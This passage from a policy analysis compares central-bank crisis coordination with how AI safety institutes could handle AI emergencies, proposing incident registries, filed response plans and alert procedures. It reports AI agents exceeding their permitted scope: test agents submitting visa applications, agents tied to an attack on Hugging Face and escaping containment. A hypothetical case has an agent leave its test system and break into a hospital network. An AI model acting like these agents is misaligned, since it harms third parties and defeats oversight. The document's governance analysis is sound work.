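| Lines after Lehman, 2008 | 3 days | Larger and new dollar lines | Fed and five central banks | Meetings, norms, independence, some agreements |
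| Sterling, 1964 | 5 days | $3 billion credit | Eleven countries and the BIS | Meetings, norms, some agreements |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | 5 days from the proposal | Channel without agreed thresholds | Two governments | Meetings |
| Standing lines, March 2020 | 6 days | Cheaper and longer dollar loans | Six central banks | All four |
| Sterling, 1961 | About a week | Credits of about $1 billion | Each lender | Meetings, norms |
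| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | At most 7 days | British test results | British institute, with Anthropic's access | None between countries |
| Runaway agents in Britain, 2026 | 7 days | Public report | British institute | None between countries |
| Nine temporary lines, March 2020 | 10 days | $450 billion in dollar lines | Fed and nine central banks | Meetings, norms, independence |
| Argentina, 2025 | 15 days from the offer | $20 billion swap | US Treasury, president and Argentina | None |
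| Austria, 1931 | Almost 3 weeks | First joint credit | BIS and a group of central banks | Meetings, some independence |
| Joint rate cut, 2008 | 23 days | Lower interest rates | Six central banks | Meetings, independence |
| Bank guarantees, 2008 | 27 days | National rescues on a common plan | Fifteen leaders, then some parliaments | Meetings |
| SARS, 2003 | 35 days | Cause of the disease | Thirteen laboratories and WHO | Norms, some agreements |
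| Debt suspension, 2020 | 37 days | Delay of poor countries' payments | G20 finance ministers and governors | Meetings |
| PHP flaws, 2026 | 71 days from discovery | Patch on an agreed date | Maintainers and private partners | Norms |
| Banks' AI defences, 2026 | 91 days | Deadline for plans | ECB | Meetings, independence |
| Paris declaration, 2026 | 104 days | Promises on testing and warnings | Governments and companies | Meetings |
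| First crisis line, 2007 | 119 days | $20 billion for the ECB | Fed and ECB | Meetings, independence |
| Health regulations, 2005 | 26 months | Duty to report outbreaks | WHO's members | Meetings |
| Bank capital rules | 2 to over 9 years | Minimum capital | Basel Committee members, then national rule-makers | Meetings, some independence |

All nine joint decisions made within ten days came from people who already met regularly, but so did most of the slower decisions. Legal independence was weak or absent in three of the nine (1961, 1964 and the US–China channel). Only the March 2020 changes relied on a complete standing agreement.

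In all nine, each participant also gave something it already controlled, whether money, a signature or a telephone number, and nobody had to accept a loss that everyone could foresee. In most of them, waiting another week would have hurt the people deciding. Without that urgency, the ECB took 91 days to set a deadline for banks, although it needed no foreign consent.

### Central banks and AI institutes on five points

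| | Central banks | AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| A tool of their own | The currency they create | Tests, reports and advice |
| Authority to use it | Statute lets most lend without asking ministers | Most can only advise; the EU can restrict a model |
| Information | Market prices and demand at their own auctions | Mostly what developers let them see |
| A common measure | The extra price of borrowing dollars | Test scores that vary with the method |
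| Interests that agree | Usually in a panic, seldom on capital rules | On methods, less on restricting an American model |

The largest difference is that AI safety institutes lack a tool for intervening. Andrew Bailey, who runs a central bank, called for an AI "kill switch" on 30 September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model, because the copies are on other people's machines.

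Institutes might also be able to use the models for defence. In October, Britain's AI minister said that two government pilot projects had used advanced AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. An official who finds a flaw and helps the owner repair it provides something useful, as a central bank does when it lends, but the official needs a developer's model to do it.

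The American position on authority is unsettled. On 9 October Trump's AI task force called incident reporting a national security obligation but named no penalty for failing to report, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). Eight days later its head, Jay Clayton, still described the reporting process as something to develop, and the task force was only considering mandatory rules (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). The task force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to make its recommendations.

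The incident behind that demand also shows that developers can have information that governments lack. During tests, Anthropic's agents submitted one visa application through the US State Department's website in May and 19 more in August. Aydogan reports that the company told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application. Although the department owned the website, it seems to have learned what happened from Anthropic.

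Central bankers can express a shortage of dollars in percentage points, but nobody can yet express a model's danger in a unit that a bank supervisor would recognise. Without a common measure, officials cannot easily tell how worried to be. In April, Tiff Macklem's committee at the Financial Stability Board had to compare the threat from Claude Mythos Preview with those from private credit and an energy crisis, and he said officials had "work to do" (Claims Journal (2026)).

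### Emergency procedures agreed in advance

An institute and a developer could agree in advance on what each will do in an emergency, as central banks do in a swap contract. The agreement would cover what counts as an emergency, whom each must call and what the developer does first.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of that year's agent incidents, blames both the agents and poor coordination among the responsible organisations. It recommends a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of the evidence and fixed terms on which outsiders can examine it. As a precedent, it cites a joint procedure that Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders developed around a simulated earthquake. The example is encouraging because the two countries' relations are difficult. Unlike earthquakes, however, agent incidents involve systems owned by companies, which can lose customers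 when the incidents become public.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a much more ambitious plan, in which several countries together could suspend risky experiments, halt a model's deployment and freeze financial flows. The plan is modeled on WHO's emergency committee, which is a weak precedent because it only advises WHO's director-general, who can declare an emergency but cannot give governments orders. An agreement between one institute and one developer is a better place to start because only two parties have to consent.

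Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to send one. Two days is much shorter than the 84 that OpenAI took to notify Australia, but still too long for a case like PHP, where attempted attacks multiplied within hours.

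### A registry of incidents and a registry of plans

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of incidents. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, they want developers to report every security incident in which a model escapes containment, and they want the body to eventually publish the reports. They also want models that can carry out cyberattacks to run at first on computers with no connection to outside networks.

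A registry might have helped during the summer's incidents. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents five days before the British institute's agents began misbehaving. A registry entry that day would have given the institute time to check its own systems, although it may have heard about the attack anyway. To help testers, entries would have to reach them promptly, since a public archive that appears a year later would mainly help researchers.

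The signatories concede that ordinary security practice could have prevented some of the incidents, according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign and regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. Even if he is right, the registry is worth having, because engineers can avoid mistakes that others have described.

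A registry of plans would record, before anything goes wrong, how each organisation intends to respond. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a version in which a public authority writes scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans for each. In its plan, each organisation states what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it has set aside. The authority checks the plans for gaps and conflicts. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

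Mengesha's argument rests partly on laboratory games about climate disasters. Players who do not know where the threshold for disaster lies contribute much less to preventing the disaster, even when they want everyone to cooperate, because they expect the others to contribute too little. Filed plans would reduce uncertainty about what others will do, but not about where the danger begins. Governments and companies also differ greatly from players in an experiment, so the results may not apply to them.

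The events of 2007 give the idea some support. The Fed and the ECB had the same facts but disagreed about whose problem the dollar shortage was, and filed plans might have revealed the disagreement before August. Yet central bankers have sometimes preferred to keep their plans vague, as the Group of Ten governors did after Herstatt failed. Mengesha accepts that AI companies will resist for a similar reason, because vagueness preserves their bargaining power, but he thinks openness without legal commitment may still improve coordination a good deal.

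### A warning system modelled on bank regulation

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a reporting and response system for AI that developers use internally, often before any outsider sees it. Company testers, independent researchers and government institutes would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a national coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a working group on hacking, biological and chemical risks, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models. Each group would have planned its first steps in advance, such as isolating a network or revoking access.

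Mehta also wants safety requirements to grow with risk, as capital requirements do. One of his measures multiplies three numbers:

effective compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Take a model with C of 100, in arbitrary units, and A of 0.8. Inside a closed test system R might be 0.02, and multiplying the three gives a score of 1.6. If the model gets out and R rises to 0.5, the score becomes 40, or 25 times as high. The summer's incidents were jumps of this kind. Mehta therefore sets a minimum R for very capable models and has the coordinator recalculate the score when a model's reach changes, but the coordinator can do that only after somebody notices the change.

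Another measure counts expert testing hours, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Mehta's illustrative weights are 1 for full access to a model's internals and 0.2 for ordinary outside access. At those weights, 500 hours of fully independent testing would count as 500 with full access but only 100 with ordinary outside access. A developer with a low total would face stricter requirements, which would give it a reason to give institutes access.

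The cases suggest that institutes could coordinate faster on the reporting system than on the safety requirements. Reports resemble the warnings that computer emergency teams already exchange, and an agency loses little by sending one. The requirements would slow some developers more than others, and governments would probably bargain over the weights, as they bargained over Japanese share gains and European mortgages in Basel. Mehta treats the Basel rules as a model of design, but their history also shows how such rules can be delayed. That supports his plan to begin with a voluntary pilot. So does his finding that neither of the American agencies he would put in charge has a mandate to collect incident reports or enforce anything.

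### Staff exchanges and exercises

Britain's agreements with Australia and Canada both mention staff exchanges. The Bank of England's early distrust of Coombs is a reason to take these exchanges seriously. The American institute has changed directors so often that relationships formed through exchanges of technical staff would probably outlast friendships between directors. On the first day of an emergency, an exchanged employee who knew both institutes' code could also spot an error like the one in Singapore's first mathematics score. Thurnherr points out that an institute without legal powers may not know what to ask a developer for. Someone who had worked at an institute with better access would have a clearer idea.

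Exercises would keep a procedure usable, as weekly auctions did for the dollar swap lines before March 2020. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that, after the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, Japan's finance minister said the group would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks. Nobody had set a date, and it is unclear whether the institutes will take part. If they don't, the finance officials will practise only with each other and will still have to find people who understand the models in a real incident.

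*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists criteria for checking whether countries are prepared, including an emergency plan that covers AI, explicit arrangements between agencies, exercises held since 2024 and reviews after real incidents. A country can meet all four and still react badly, but one that has never held an exercise has not found out whether its plan works.

### A stability board for AI

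In mid-September Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, said it would make sense to create an AI counterpart to the FSB. He was governor of the Bank of Canada during the joint rate cut of 2008 and chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 colleagues on 22 September and said the proposed board would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December, days after an attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon called the board more urgent but would not say whether anyone had agreed to create it (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

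The G20 leaders built the FSB from an existing forum in April 2009, almost seven months after Lehman failed. An AI board could build on the institutes' network in the same way. On the model of the FSB, which includes authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions (FSB, 2026), it would bring institutes, finance officials and perhaps China into one organisation. Regular meetings would make first contact quicker.

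Greater speed would not solve the problem of access. The FSB's members met promptly about Mythos but still had to ask Anthropic for a briefing. Bailey was still asking for more model testing and better incident reporting in November, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. Solomon's board would need more power than the FSB has, because the FSB doesn't inspect banks or approve their products. Much of that power would have to come from Washington, and Trump opposes international regulation of AI.

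Britain plans to make AI the main subject of its G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global principles, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Agreeing on such principles is a form of rule-making, which has been slow in every case so far. The principles could give an emergency procedure political support, but the institutes should exchange telephone numbers without waiting for them.

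### Objections and replies

A developer that reports its own failure may lose customers to a competitor that keeps quiet. Rivals can still share what they know if each gets credit, as the SARS laboratories did. Standard forms can also leave out trade secrets, as Mehta proposes. Military rivalry is harder to overcome. A government that learns how to break into foreign computers may prefer to keep the method secret and use it, as the NSA did for years with a flaw in Windows, and no institute could force it to disclose the method.

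China's absence could leave the network without reports from a country that builds some of the most capable open-weight models. SARS shows how much time other countries can lose when officials in the country where a danger begins stay silent. The institutes could pass alerts to Beijing through the US–China channel once someone is there to answer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that China, the EU and the United States are independently reaching similar conclusions about emergency preparedness, including early incident reports. China and the United States could therefore exchange warnings without testing models together, though they would still need to agree on a threshold for sending them.

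An alert that tells ten institutes about an unpatched flaw gives attackers ten places to steal it from. A short alert can reduce this risk by naming the affected software without explaining how to exploit the flaw. Such secrets can hold for a while, as the PHP embargo did, but the institutes would also need a plan for a leak.

If the institutes could halt a release, a few unelected testers could cost a company a great deal of money, and people at a foreign company could not vote out the government that employed the testers. The FOMC faces a similar complaint. A halt could expire after 48 hours unless a minister or court renewed it, and the institute could publish its reasons afterwards, as the FOMC publishes its minutes. A warning would not need these safeguards, because it leaves the decision to whoever receives it.

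False alarms may be the best reason to go slowly. Mengesha notes that they damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that institutes examine 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which ten are dangerous. Their test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises nine true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the alarms are real. If a second institute retests every flagged event and its errors are independent of the first's, about eight true alarms and two or three false ones remain, so about 77% are real.

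The second check is useful only if the institutes make different mistakes, which becomes less likely as they adopt the same software and automated graders. They could keep one independent method for confirming alarms. They could respond to a first alarm with steps that are easy to reverse, such as stopping a test, and save disruptive steps for confirmed alarms. In October, Dutch hospital websites went offline over a danger that officials soon judged smaller than they had feared.

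### A hypothetical alarm

In a hypothetical case, staff at the British institute see at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday that an agent has left their test system. The agent runs on an unreleased American model. The logs show that it used an unknown flaw in common hospital software to enter the network of a hospital in Osaka.

The column on the right assumes that institutes and developers have signed an emergency procedure, filed their plans and practised them, but that no institute has gained new power to issue orders.

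| Hours after detection | Today's arrangements | Proposed arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | The institute stops its tests and isolates the machines | The institute does the same |
| 1 to 3 | Staff call the developer and look for a contact at the hospital | A duty officer sends a one-page alert to the developer, the software's maker and all member institutes |
| 3 to 6 | Officials and lawyers discuss what they may tell other countries about the model | The developer follows its filed plan and pauses outside tests of that model; Japan's emergency team calls the hospital |
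| 6 to 24 | The hospital and the software's maker learn of the break-in; close allies may hear through intelligence channels | A second institute checks the logs with its own method, then confirms or cancels the alert |
| 24 to 48 | The developer prepares any report it owes the EU | Members advise their own hospitals to restrict access to the software |
| 48 | EU deadline, if the agent seriously disrupted critical infrastructure | The pause ends unless the developer and the institute extend it |
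| 168 | The institute tells the public | The institute publishes its first findings and adds them to the registry |

The first hour and the seventh day in the middle column are based on what the British institute did in July. The 48-hour deadline comes from the EU's code, and the other times are guesses. The hospital in Osaka would gain only a few hours, because the institute would try to reach it either way. Hospitals elsewhere would gain most, since they could learn of the danger on the second or third day instead of the eighth. The software's maker would still have to write a patch, which took 71 days for PHP.

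The proposed column assumes that the institute has the model. If the developer's own staff had run the test, the first hour would begin when they noticed the escape and decided to report it.

Suppose that at noon the White House asks the developer to say nothing to foreigners. Under today's arrangements, the lawyers in London would still be talking, and Japan might hear nothing official for days. Under the proposed arrangements, the alert would already have gone out, because the developer had agreed to its terms months earlier. Washington could still punish the institute by cutting off its access to the next model, as it did in September.
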